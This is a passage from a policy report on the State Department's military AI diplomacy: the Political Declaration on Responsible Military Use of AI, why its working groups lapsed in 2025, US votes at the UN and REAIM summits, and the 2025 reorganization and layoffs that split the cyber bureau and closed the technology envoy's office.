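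After the renaming, all the bureau's AI work continued what it had begun as AVC, under the same assistant secretary. In spring 2024 it was running follow-up work on the Political Declaration with other governments, and in May, Stewart's deputy, Paul Dean, briefed journalists in the Asia-Pacific region on responsible military use of AI, as well as chemical weapons and nuclear transparency, as recorded in the State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). The new name did not give the bureau the lead on AI with China, since the acting technology envoy helped lead the delegation to the Geneva talks that month.

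The bureau did gain a public statement that AI was part of its job. That could have strengthened its claim to military AI issues or helped persuade Congress to pay for more specialists. Neither benefit appears in the 2024 budget request, and neither had much time to develop, because the department eliminated ADS through a merger in July 2025, 20 months after naming it.

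## The Political Declaration on military AI and why its work stopped

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was the arms control bureau's main project on AI. It had an agreed text, more than 50 partner governments and a schedule of meetings, so it is the clearest measure of what the bureau could do. The work stopped in 2025, the same year the department laid off staff and eliminated the bureau through a merger, but the dates suggest that these cuts were not the cause.

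### What governments agreed to do

The State Department unveiled the first version on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and issued the final one that November. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* opens with general principles, among them that military AI must comply with international law and that humans in the chain of command remain responsible for it. It then lists ten measures. Governments should:

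1. have their armed forces adopt and apply the principles;
2. take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law, and consider how AI could help protect civilians;
3. have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons;
4. work to minimize unintended bias;
5. make sure the personnel involved take appropriate care;
6. use methods, data and documentation that their own defense staff can understand and audit;
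7. train the people who use or approve AI systems to know the systems' limits;
8. give each system an explicit, well-defined use;
9. test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and check that systems which keep learning do not lose their safety features;
10. build in safeguards, such as the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a law of war adviser to the US Army, explain it line by line in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023). By their account, the measures apply to any AI a military uses, including software for payroll, promotions and intelligence, and testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. The training measure is partly meant to prevent automation bias, the habit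 of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking it through. The audit measure provides for audits by a military's own staff, not by outsiders.

Endorsing governments also promised to publicize their commitment, to release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out, and to keep meeting. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and there are no inspections. The declaration has no provision for governments to warn each other about accidents. It reduces risk indirectly, since each military is supposed to field fewer systems that fail, but outsiders have little way of telling whether any military has done so.

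### Why it is not a treaty

The Declaration is not legally binding. In this, the State Department and the Pentagon followed a long-standing American position in talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. A group of government experts, set up in 2016, holds these talks in Geneva and decides by consensus. By 2023 it had not agreed even on a definition of the weapons. Most governments wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and some others did not.

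The United States argued that existing law already governs military AI adequately and that voluntary good practice lets armed forces develop the technology while limiting its dangers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law. A voluntary text also needs no Senate vote, which makes it much quicker to agree on.

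Supporters of a treaty criticized the Declaration. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused Washington of trying to undermine the treaty effort. The campaign was right that the United States did not want a treaty, a position it has held under both parties. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia led to a watered-down agreement at UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. But Austria, which had formally proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, later agreed to lead one of the Declaration's working groups, so it evidently thought the two efforts could coexist.

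### The missing nuclear commitment

The February 2023 version listed twelve practices. The one that received the most press attention asked governments to keep human "control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Headlines in the Washington Examiner (*Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*) and DefenseScoop (*US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*) focused on it.

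The November version had ten measures and left out the nuclear measure. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to rebuild consensus on nuclear norms. It also noted that no other government had publicly signed the first draft.

The nuclear clause probably reduced support for the Declaration. Its removal came just before the first endorsements, and the subject has remained sensitive. China declined to back the outcome document of the 2024 REAIM summit mainly because of similar language on nuclear weapons. Britain and France endorsed the Declaration's November text, yet in 2025 they voted against a UN resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems. That resolution covered more than the 2023 clause, so the comparison is loose.

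If that reading is right, the bureau gave up the Declaration's most direct protection against catastrophe to gain wide support for the rest. Biden and Xi returned to the nuclear idea in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over nuclear use in a joint statement that needed no endorsement from other states.

### Endorsers, the plenary and the working groups

Support grew quickly once the text had changed. On 1 November 2023, during the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By 13 November, the day the arms control bureau changed its name, 45 had endorsed it, according to Wang of the South China Morning Post. The total reached 54, including the United States, by March 2024.

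More than half the endorsers were European, but Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined. China did not. CNAS thought the list still lacked some of America's most important military allies. Endorsing required little of a government, so the totals are much better evidence of how well American diplomats could persuade and organize than of any change in how armed forces behave.

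The arms control bureau published the original text and ran the diplomacy, while the Pentagon supplied most of the technical knowledge. Their roles were clear at the first plenary, held outside Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Assistant Secretary Stewart opened it, and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, closed it. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the declaration and 14 were observers.

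The agenda drew on the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, adopted in 2020 under President Trump, and its newer Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials. Stewart told the news site Breaking Defense that the Pentagon's decade of experience had been "invaluable". She said the department wanted this forum so that governments could discuss military problems with each other behind closed doors. The UN brings together all countries on all issues, and the REAIM summits include campaigners and companies.

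The participants set up three working groups to run for a year. The groups' subjects, which Breaking Defense described in *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), covered every measure except the general one on adopting the principles.

| Working group | Chairs | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
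| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, documentation that staff can audit, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, unintended bias |

The United States chose to lead the most technical group, where Mortelmans said it had a "comparative advantage". Four other governments shared the remaining leadership roles. This spread the workload and gave the process a chance of surviving if the United States lost interest, but the process did not survive.

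The full group was to meet again in 2025, at a place still to be chosen. In the meantime, the endorsers shared practices among their experts and helped each other build skills, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an undated UN Web TV recording of a side event at the UN. The working groups' output is unclear.

### When the work ended

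The United States does not seem to have announced an end to the process. The plainest account is Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published the week of the February 2026 summit. It reports that participants held a plenary and set up working groups, and that the process stopped with the change of administration in 2025. Soon after the summit, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also described the Declaration's work on building skills as something "previously done".

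Neither account gives the month the work stopped, but the schedule narrows it down. The working groups had a year from March 2024, so they should have finished around March 2025, and the second plenary would have followed. Just Security mentions only one plenary, so the second apparently never met. Rubio announced the reorganization on 22 April 2025, and the layoffs came in July.

The process had therefore probably stalled about four months before the department laid people off. That date is uncertain because officials may have kept up quiet contact with their counterparts into the summer, which would have left little public trace.

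### The policy turn at the UN and REAIM

The administration first set out its position on military AI in detail at the UN on 27 October 2025. Its delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" (the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025)).

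The committee then voted on a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain. The vote took place on 6 November, although some accounts wrongly place it in October. The United States voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It had voted for the previous year's version, which only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

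The committee vote was 163 to 5 in favor according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that tracks disarmament votes, but 166 to 5 according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations.

The main new element was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, which the UN Secretariat estimated would cost about $78,000 (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The Dutch delegate described a gradual process without a "fixed endpoint". Russia's delegate said the country opposed the text because it promoted a Western idea of "responsible use". The United States voted with Russia, although it had done more than almost any other country to develop that idea.

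The same day, the United States also voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. That vote is weaker evidence about the Trump administration, because Britain and France voted the same way.

In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published a new AI strategy. It called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security. The strategy also allowed AI for "any lawful use", whereas the Declaration had called for more than legality, including rigorous testing, training and senior review. This difference soon came up in a contract dispute, in which the AI company Anthropic insisted in February that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reported.

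The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The United States sent a much smaller delegation than it had to the 2024 Seoul summit, and neither it nor China endorsed the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it at the summit, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total had reached 40 by 26 February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school.

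| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, 40 by 26 February | No | No |

The American decision was only one reason for the fall. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of signing any joint statement. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. RSIS also blamed the delay of the summit, which had been due in the second half of 2025.

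The text's content makes the American refusal more telling. The version published by Spain's Foreign Ministry calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and for audit trails, which closely resemble measures in the Declaration. It goes further in places, for example in calling for ways to report incidents. But like the Declaration, it is voluntary, and the REAIM process is outside the UN.

The withdrawal continued in February 2026, when the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a new UN scientific panel on AI, which 117 countries supported (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*). The United States also missed the Geneva meeting on military AI in June (Klare, 2026). Other governments continued the work, and by early November the UN had adopted the military AI resolution for a third year (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI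 in military for third year*, South Korean government website, 2026).

### The administration's case against global rules

The administration's first objection is about sovereignty. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation warned that the 2025 resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology and American forces. The resolution set up no such regime, and a three-day discussion is very different from one. The worry about where it might lead is more reasonable.

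The sponsors had declined to set an endpoint for the process. Just Security, which supports the process, wrote that the Geneva meeting appeared to be a step toward a formal working group. It also noted that binding agreements are easier to adopt in the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, than in the Geneva expert group, which does. A government that opposes binding rules on its weapons has some reason to resist early steps toward them.

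The delegation also argued that the United States did not need the UN to make it responsible. It pointed out that the Pentagon had been the first in the world to publish a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It claimed that AI would reduce accidental harm by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield, and would increase confidence in arms control agreements. Stewart had made much the same claims about AI's benefits in 2023.

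Another argument is that rules could put careful governments at a disadvantage if their rivals ignore them. Even the Dutch defense minister, whose government helped found REAIM, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear limiting themselves when adversaries do not. Neither China nor Russia endorsed the Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn, who want more cooperation, complained that UN talks move at a "glacial pace" and risk losing touch with the systems armies already use.

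These arguments explain the UN vote fairly well, but not why the Declaration lapsed, because the Declaration had no central authority and spread American practices to other armed forces. A US fact sheet from 2023 also described it as preserving the right to self-defense. The delegation said it welcomed engagement on military AI "outside the UN", which is where the Declaration's meetings took place. In both of its autumn statements, the delegation boasted of the American record on responsible military AI without mentioning the Declaration.

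The administration kept some channels open. In June 2026 a senior State Department official said talks with allies on AI were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Five months later Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. The administration seems to object mainly to large multilateral groups and lasting processes that it does not control, and much less to norms themselves.

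### Staff shortage or a change of policy

A staff shortage is, at first sight, a plausible explanation for why the work stopped. The office that covered AI was small and also handled several other subjects, so keeping in touch with more than 50 governments, co-chairing a working group and planning a plenary would have stretched it. Losing two or three people who knew the foreign counterparts could have halted the work, and some such staff may have left before July 2025.

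But the process seems to have stalled before the layoffs, while the bureau still existed. Several later decisions also needed hardly any staff. The United States already had diplomats in the First Committee, who could have voted yes as easily as no. Its delegation in A Coruña could have endorsed a voluntary text with little effort. And if the department had still been interested but lacked staff, it could have asked Canada, Portugal, Austria or Bahrain to host the second plenary.

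The policy explanation also has a gap, because the administration's detailed statements on military AI date from October 2025 or later. The process had apparently stopped well before then, so the statements cannot establish what officials were thinking that spring. The Declaration may at first have lapsed through neglect, since new administrations often pause their predecessors' projects and DiNanno did not become under secretary until October. By the time a senior official was in place to revive it, the White House had made clear that it disliked such processes.

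On balance, the order of events suggests that the work stopped because of policy, or at least a lack of interest at the top, rather than a loss of capacity. The bureau had the mandate, some staff and a running process, but the White House had stopped using it. DiNanno also told senators in March 2026 that the reorganized department was "better aligned and suited" to current challenges, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it could no longer run a project it wanted.

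The cuts matter more for the Declaration's future. A later administration could endorse a REAIM text or change a UN vote in a day, but reviving the Declaration would take officials who know its history and know their counterparts in more than 50 governments. The old bureau's civil servants held much of that knowledge, and the department would have to replace any who left in 2025.

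## The 2025 reorganization plan and the July layoffs

The Political Declaration lapsed while the State Department was planning to reorganize its domestic offices and cut their staff. AI was a small part of that planning, but the offices that worked on AI followed the same timetable and layoff rules as the others, and those rules strongly influenced which specialists the department kept.

### From the April plan to the July notices

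In February 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to prepare reorganizations and "large-scale reductions in force", according to FedScoop's *State Department reorganization impacts science, cyber bureaus*. Rubio announced the State Department's plan on 22 April. It would reduce the number of bureaus and offices from 734 to 602, move 137 of the remaining ones elsewhere in the department, and cut domestic staff by 15 percent. Defense One's *State to slash 15% of domestic staff, eliminate 132 offices* (2025) reported that layoff notices were to go out by 1 July. The plan made no changes to embassies or consulates.

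The announcement set out most of the new organization chart but left most staffing decisions open, and each under secretary was still working on a staffing plan. Rubio said in a television interview that bureau heads, many of them career diplomats, would propose how to reach the 15 percent target (The Foreign Service Journal, *Talking Points*, 2025). His spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, told reporters that nobody was losing a job that day and called the plan "a roadmap" (Amiri, Lee and Knickmeyer, *Marco Rubio unveils massive State Department overhaul*, 2025).

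The detailed version, which the department sent to Congress on 29 May, ran to more than 130 pages and kept the 1 July deadline. A federal court had already issued an injunction barring State and 19 other agencies from carrying out such plans. Defense One's *New plans detail State Department layoffs and changes* (2025) found it unclear how the department meant to comply. Government lawyers argued that the injunction did not cover the State Department's cuts. In June Judge Susan Illston, in San Francisco, ruled that it did, and the Justice Department agreed to hold back layoff notices due to go out the next day (Daily Herald's *Judge halts Rubio’s plan to lay off almost 2,000 State Dept. employees*).

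The Supreme Court lifted the injunction on 8 July, and the department sent layoff notices three days later. Notices arrived in batches because of technical faults, some went out by mistake, and some went to people whose managers had recently told them their offices were safe, according to Government Executive's *State Department lays off 1,350 employees* (2025). The department told staff it had no plans for further layoffs and would finish moving offices by 4 August.

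### Reconciling the numbers

The department sent layoff notices to 1,353 people, including 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. A May 2026 statement from the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a civil service union, mistakenly gives the number of civil servants as 1,350, which is roughly the total for both services.

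The larger figures come from the State Department's May notice to Congress, the *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), which listed 18,730 domestic employees as of 4 May 2025. The department planned to lay off up to 1,873 of them, or 10 percent. Another 1,575 had already said they would leave voluntarily, many through deferred resignation, in which employees agree to leave but stay on the payroll until a set date. The two groups totaled up to 3,448 people, or 18.4 percent. The figure of 19 percent that sometimes appears comes from dividing a rounded 3,400 by a rounded 18,000.

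The 15 percent cut announced in April was a target for bureaus that had not yet made their plans, while the 18.4 percent in May was a ceiling that included voluntary departures. In July the department issued 520 fewer layoff notices than the ceiling allowed. Those 1,353 notices and the 1,575 voluntary departures add up to 2,928, which fits the "nearly 3,000" that the department announced and is 15.6 percent of the baseline. The cut was therefore close to what Rubio had announced in April, although layoffs accounted for fewer than half of the departures. The drop since January 2025 was probably larger, because the baseline excluded anyone who had left before 4 May.

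Averages hide a lot here. The May notice broke down the planned cuts by family of bureaus:

| Family | Staff, 4 May 2025 | Planned layoffs (maximum) | Voluntary departures | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 11,375 | 897 | 796 | 15% |
| Secretary's office | 2,070 | 51 | 189 | 12% |
| Political Affairs, including the regional bureaus | 1,942 | 112 | 162 | 14% |
| Arms Control and International Security (T) | 1,099 | 141 | 104 | 22% |
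| Public Diplomacy | 768 | 88 | 80 | 22% |
| Foreign Assistance and Human Rights | 767 | 386 | 145 | 69% |
| Economic Growth | 709 | 198 | 99 | 42% |
| **Whole department** | **18,730** | **1,873** | **1,575** | **18%** |

About 60 percent of the domestic staff work in the management family, which includes the passport and visa operations and the security agents that the department exempted from layoffs. Outside management, the planned cut was 24 percent. The planned cut to the arms control family was near that average, and was a much larger share of its staff than the planned cut to the regional bureaus' family.

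More than two-fifths of the departures planned for the arms control family were voluntary, so the department did not choose which people and knowledge it lost through them. Staff with technical skills that private companies want had the easiest time finding other work, so they were probably well represented among those who volunteered to leave.

### How a reduction in force picks people

Once the department has chosen which positions to abolish, rules determine which employees lose their jobs. Each employee is compared with a pool of colleagues called the "competitive area". As The Dispatch's *Layoffs Signal a Makeover at the State Department* explains, the normal guidance lets people of similar rank and skills compete across the whole department. Managers work out how many positions of a given kind they must cut, rank everyone who holds one on a points system, and lay off the lowest-ranked.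 That suits the Foreign Service, whose officers change jobs every few years, so the job someone holds on a particular day is a poor measure of that person's value.

In May and June 2025 the department rewrote its layoff rules. It created more than 700 competitive areas for civil servants and nearly 800 for the Foreign Service, most of them small units. Employees now competed only with others in the same unit, and if the department closed the unit, everyone in it lost their jobs, regardless of their record. For Foreign Service officers, the outcome depended on where they worked on 29 May, the day Rubio signed the final plans. Some had been in Washington for only a few days. Others had moved to posts abroad by July and got layoff notices anyway, which left vacancies in the embassies and regional bureaus that the plan was supposed to strengthen.

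Narrow competitive areas have some advantages. When employees compete for jobs across the whole department, closing one office can displace people in another that the department wants to keep as it is, and the process takes longer. A secretary who has decided that an office has no purpose may reasonably want to close it without disrupting others.

The new layoff rules were risky for scarce specialists, though. Suppose the department had four people who knew the military AI rules well, and all four worked in a unit on the closure list. They would lose their jobs whatever their ratings, even if a surviving bureau needed their knowledge, unless a manager noticed in time and moved them. Specialists were safe if the people drawing up the list knew which desks had staff with rare knowledge.

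The July layoffs suggest that officials often did not know who would be left to do the work they were reassigning. Deputy Secretary Michael Rigas, who led the reorganization, told a House committee that regional bureaus would take over work under the Global Fragility Act, a 2019 law on stabilizing countries in conflict. Lawmakers replied that the department seemed to have laid off all the staff who had done that work. The notice to Congress had also assigned it to a different office. Employees in the science cooperation office, who expected to be laid off, spent their last weeks handing projects to colleagues in other units. On 11 July they learned that some of those colleagues had been laid off too. According to one former official, the technology envoy's office also lost most of its subject experts, although the department had told Congress that the office's functions would move to the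 cyber bureau.

The May notice reassigned hundreds of functions on the department's organization chart, but the department can continue each one only if someone who understands the work moves with it.

### Rubio's reasons and the objections

Rubio's case for the reorganization began with duplication. The May notice said that the department's domestic side had grown considerably over 25 years and that offices with overlapping mandates slowed its response to crises. An official who briefed reporters on the layoffs said the department had three offices handling sanctions and would now have one. The official blamed the arrangement of the offices and said their staff had been doing good work. The notice was harsher about the human rights offices, which it described as prone to "ideological capture and radicalism".

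In a second complaint, Rubio wrote that everything in the department "takes too much time, costs too much money, involves too many individuals". According to The Foreign Service Journal, he told senators in May that decisions should be made as close as possible to the embassies, which he called the front line of diplomacy, and that foreign aid belonged with the rest of foreign policy instead of in a separate agency. The plan therefore moved work from the functional bureaus to the regional ones. It also had to make room for what was left of USAID, the aid agency the administration was dismantling.

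Cost is a less certain motive. Rubio mentioned rising costs in April, but in May he told senators that his approach "isn't about saving money". The White House budget office had meanwhile proposed cutting the department's budget by almost half. Just Security suggested that Rubio might be reorganizing early to protect parts of the department before the budget decisions came. That would help explain why his plan was milder than a draft, which he said was not real, that had circulated the weekend before.

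Former officials disagreed about whether the diagnosis was right. Tibor Nagy, who ran the Africa bureau in Trump's first term and came back briefly in 2025 to help with the transition, told The Dispatch that functional bureaus should advise and regional bureaus should act, and that single-issue bureaus had too often been making the decisions. Eric Rubin, a former ambassador with nearly four decades at the department, said the regional bureau almost always won when a dispute between the two reached the top. Both men spoke from experience and had no figures. Rubin's account fits better with the small staff and lost arguments that Schwartz and Wier described in the arms control family, and Just Security also described the regional bureaus as already having the upper hand.

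If Rubin is right, the plan strengthened the side that was already winning. That matters more for AI than for many subjects. A country desk can follow Japan's AI policy well, but no single desk covers an agreement among 50 governments on testing military AI. Dan Spokojny, a former diplomat who runs a think tank on reforming the department, made the general point to The Dispatch that some problems look very different to someone who sees only one country's part of them. He accepted that there was duplication and that regional staff sometimes know more than a functional office does.

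Few people outside the department defended the way it carried out the layoffs. Nagy supported the general direction of the reorganization but thought there were "much, much better ways" of doing it. Rubin asked why the department had not moved experienced people to jobs where it needed them, since the administration could assign staff as it liked. Ellen McCarthy, who led the department's intelligence bureau in Trump's first term, questioned why that bureau had not been exempt. William Burns, a former ambassador and CIA director, said he was worried about a weaker diplomatic service at a dangerous time, not about the jobs themselves. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, called the loss of expertise a "catastrophic blow" in a statement quoted by 1A's *If You Can Keep It* (2026). Its outgoing president, Tom Yazdgerdi, compared the selection of staff for layoffs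 to Russian roulette.

The department's replies were inconsistent. Rigas told Congress that the process had been competitive and had weighed experience, performance and skills. The notices to staff and the official statements instead described a choice among functions, in which the department cut "non-core" or duplicative offices. Representative Ami Bera pointed out the contradiction in a May 2026 letter. He argued that a merit-based process would have let people in abolished positions apply for other jobs, and that merit was irrelevant if the department was choosing among functions. Bera's argument is stronger, because merit cannot affect who stays when a pool contains only a handful of people and the department is closing their unit.

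A senior official told reporters that it had taken three months to get a list of who worked in the building, and offered this as proof of how badly the place was run (Fox News). The delay may well show that, but citing it may hurt the department's case more than it helps. Leaders who had trouble finding out who their employees were can't have known much about which of them had skills that would be hard to replace.

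The department's inspector general had found in June 2025 that there was no strategic workforce plan for absorbing USAID, though the department had already decided to hire 308 people for the work, according to Defense One's *Ready, slash, aim* (2025). The GAO had criticized the 2005 reorganization of the arms control bureaus for much the same lack of preparation.

### Congress and the courts, 2025–2026

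Congress split mostly along party lines. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, backed the April plan as a vision for the fights ahead. Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the department, said it raised grave doubts about whether the United States would keep the capacity to lead. In a letter of 16 May, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2025) complained that the department was ignoring requests for information, and said that the law required it to consult Congress and that some of the changes might need legislation. Senator Jeanne Shaheen and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the two foreign affairs committees, said they would welcome reforms made "with a scalpel, not a chain saw" (CBS News' *State Department planning to shrink U.S. staff*).

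None of this could stop the plan, because the department had given the required notice and told Congress it saw no need for new legislation. In July, after the layoff notices had gone out, Senator Chris Coons pressed Rigas to keep some of the laid-off staff while they were still on paid leave. Rigas said they could apply for vacancies, then acknowledged that a hiring freeze made this impossible.

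Congress passed one binding restriction, in November 2025. The law that ended a 43-day government shutdown barred agencies from spending money to start, carry out or announce layoffs through 30 January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Judge temporarily blocks State Department layoffs* (2025). Democrats who crossed party lines to vote for the bill promoted that clause. It came too late for most of the people laid off in July. Civil servants generally had 60 days of paid leave, and most left the payroll in September. Foreign Service officers had 120 days, so they were due to leave in November, but the shutdown had delayed their departure.

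On 2 December the department told more than 250 people, mainly Foreign Service officers, that their employment would end on 5 December. According to News From The States, the group also included several civil servants whose departures the department had postponed because they had recently given birth or had medical problems. Meeks accused Rubio of ignoring the law. The unions AFSA and AFGE went to court, and Illston issued a temporary order and then, on 17 December, an injunction.

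The court had to decide whether the new law cancelled the July notices or only froze them. The government appealed, withdrew the appeal and told the unions it would rescind the notices, and then changed its mind. Government Executive's *After confusion, State will move forward with hundreds of layoffs* (2026) describes a hearing on 9 January at which the unions' lawyer warned that a freeze would let the department dismiss people within days of its ending. Illston agreed, and said she could not understand why the government was fighting the point. But the July notices predated both the shutdown and the law, and she concluded that they could stand. Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026) reported that she called it "a very close call".

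The department ended the employment of more than 200 Foreign Service members on 5 May 2026. AFSA (2026) said they included officers with rare language skills and specialists with decades of experience, and that the department was recruiting new officers at the same time, while the country was in an active conflict with Iran. More than 20 AFGE members lost their jobs the same day. The litigation had kept this group on the payroll for five more months. AFGE (2026) said it would keep seeking reinstatement for the civil servants. In September 2026, a settlement between unions and the administration rescinded a policy on mass layoffs during the shutdown (Heckman, 2026). The settlement probably does little for the State Department's staff because their layoff notices predated the shutdown, which was also the deciding factor in the January hearing.

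Oversight continued through 2026, mostly after the fact. In July, a year after the layoffs, Democrats promoted a bill that would let ousted Foreign Service officers rejoin without retaking the entrance test, according to Newhouse (2026), in *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price*. The bill would not require the department to take anyone back. In October the inspector general put the cost of paid leave for employees with 2025 layoff notices at $3.2 million every two weeks (Newhouse (2026), in *Cut first, measure later*). That cost is partly a result of the litigation, since people the department wanted to dismiss in November stayed on until May.

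The administration also made dismissals harder to contest. At the start of October, Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* that the administration had limited the board's power to challenge removals, on the ground that the secretary has the final say.

By the end of that month, the department had opened a Lateral Entry Pilot Program to bring in mid-career hires. In principle, the specialists it had let go could return through the program, but Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs* that former employees "haven't had much luck" in the hiring process.

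## Splitting the cyber bureau and closing the technology envoy's office

In its July 2025 reorganization, the State Department laid off staff at the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), split the bureau's divisions among three under secretaries and closed the technology envoy's office, S/TECH. Yet it had told Congress in May that CDP would take over the envoy's work, including AI.

### Where each piece of the cyber bureau went

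Rubio's April 2025 chart moved CDP from the deputy secretary to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment, whose bureaus are called the "E family". The State Department's May notice to Congress then split up the bureau, which had at first appeared to be moving intact. The notice assigned the three offices of the cyberspace security division to the new Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET), and the digital freedom office to a policy staff reporting to the under secretary for public diplomacy.

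Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported the rest in July, citing people familiar with the plans. The office for strategy, programs and communications split in two. Its strategy and communications staff joined the personal staff of the E under secretary, while the people who manage foreign cyber aid stayed in CDP. The internet policy division also stayed in CDP. The staff numbers below come from the GAO's January 2024 audit, which gave none for the strategy office.

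| Part of CDP | Staff in the GAO audit | New home | Under secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | 37 | ET | Arms Control and International Security (T) |
| International Information and Communications Policy | 37 | Stayed in CDP | Economic Growth (E) |
| Digital Freedom | 6 | Public diplomacy policy staff | Public Diplomacy (R) |
| Strategy and communications | Unclear | Under secretary's personal staff | Economic Growth (E) |
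| Foreign cyber aid programs | Unclear | Stayed in CDP | Economic Growth (E) |

CDP's pieces now answer to three under secretaries, as the scattered offices it replaced did before 2022.

The date of the split is uncertain. The CyberScoop opinion article puts it on 1 July, the date printed on Rubio's chart, but a court injunction still barred the department from carrying out the plan that day. Cybersecurity Dive described parts of the bureau as still moving after the layoffs of 11 July. The moves probably took place over the following weeks.

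Digital Freedom was the smallest division. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the department effectively closed it, though many of its staff moved to the public diplomacy side. The division had worked on privacy and human rights, and threats to these made up much of the list of AI dangers in the department's May 2024 digital strategy.

### What the layoffs took from each office

CDP lost between nine and 11 people on 11 July, according to Cybersecurity Dive's sources. Five worked on bilateral and regional affairs, including the team's director. Two more worked in the strategy office, including its deputy director. Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary who ran the cyberspace security division, also received a dismissal notice, but it was not yet final because senior executives can appeal.

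| Office | Staff before the layoffs | Reported losses, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CDP as a whole | 108 positions in 2024 | 9 to 11 people |
| CDP's bilateral and regional team | 8, or about 10 | 5 people |
| S/TECH | Unclear; five civil servants and some Foreign Service officers | All five civil servants |
| Office of Science and Technology Cooperation | About 20 | About 17 |
| Science and Technology Adviser's office | Unclear, perhaps five | Unclear |

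Reports give different figures for the bilateral team. Cybersecurity Dive counted eight people, while Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* reported that five people were about half the team.

The layoffs amounted to between 8 and 10 percent of CDP's total positions. The share of staff laid off was probably higher, because others had already accepted deferred resignation or early retirement and some positions may have been vacant. Transferring the security division removed more than three times as many people from the bureau as the layoffs did.

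The bilateral team's losses mattered more than the overall percentage suggests, because its diplomats dealt with particular countries on digital policy and CDP's AI work had consisted largely of such contacts. Three people could not have maintained many of those relationships.

The loss at S/TECH is harder to measure because the office's total size was never clear. Losing all five of its civil servants severely damaged its expertise, and the department's new layoff rules made such a complete loss likely for any small unit it closed. Some Foreign Service officers remained in July, with no indication of where they would go. It is unclear how many of the five civil servants specialized in AI, because the office also covered quantum computing and biotechnology.

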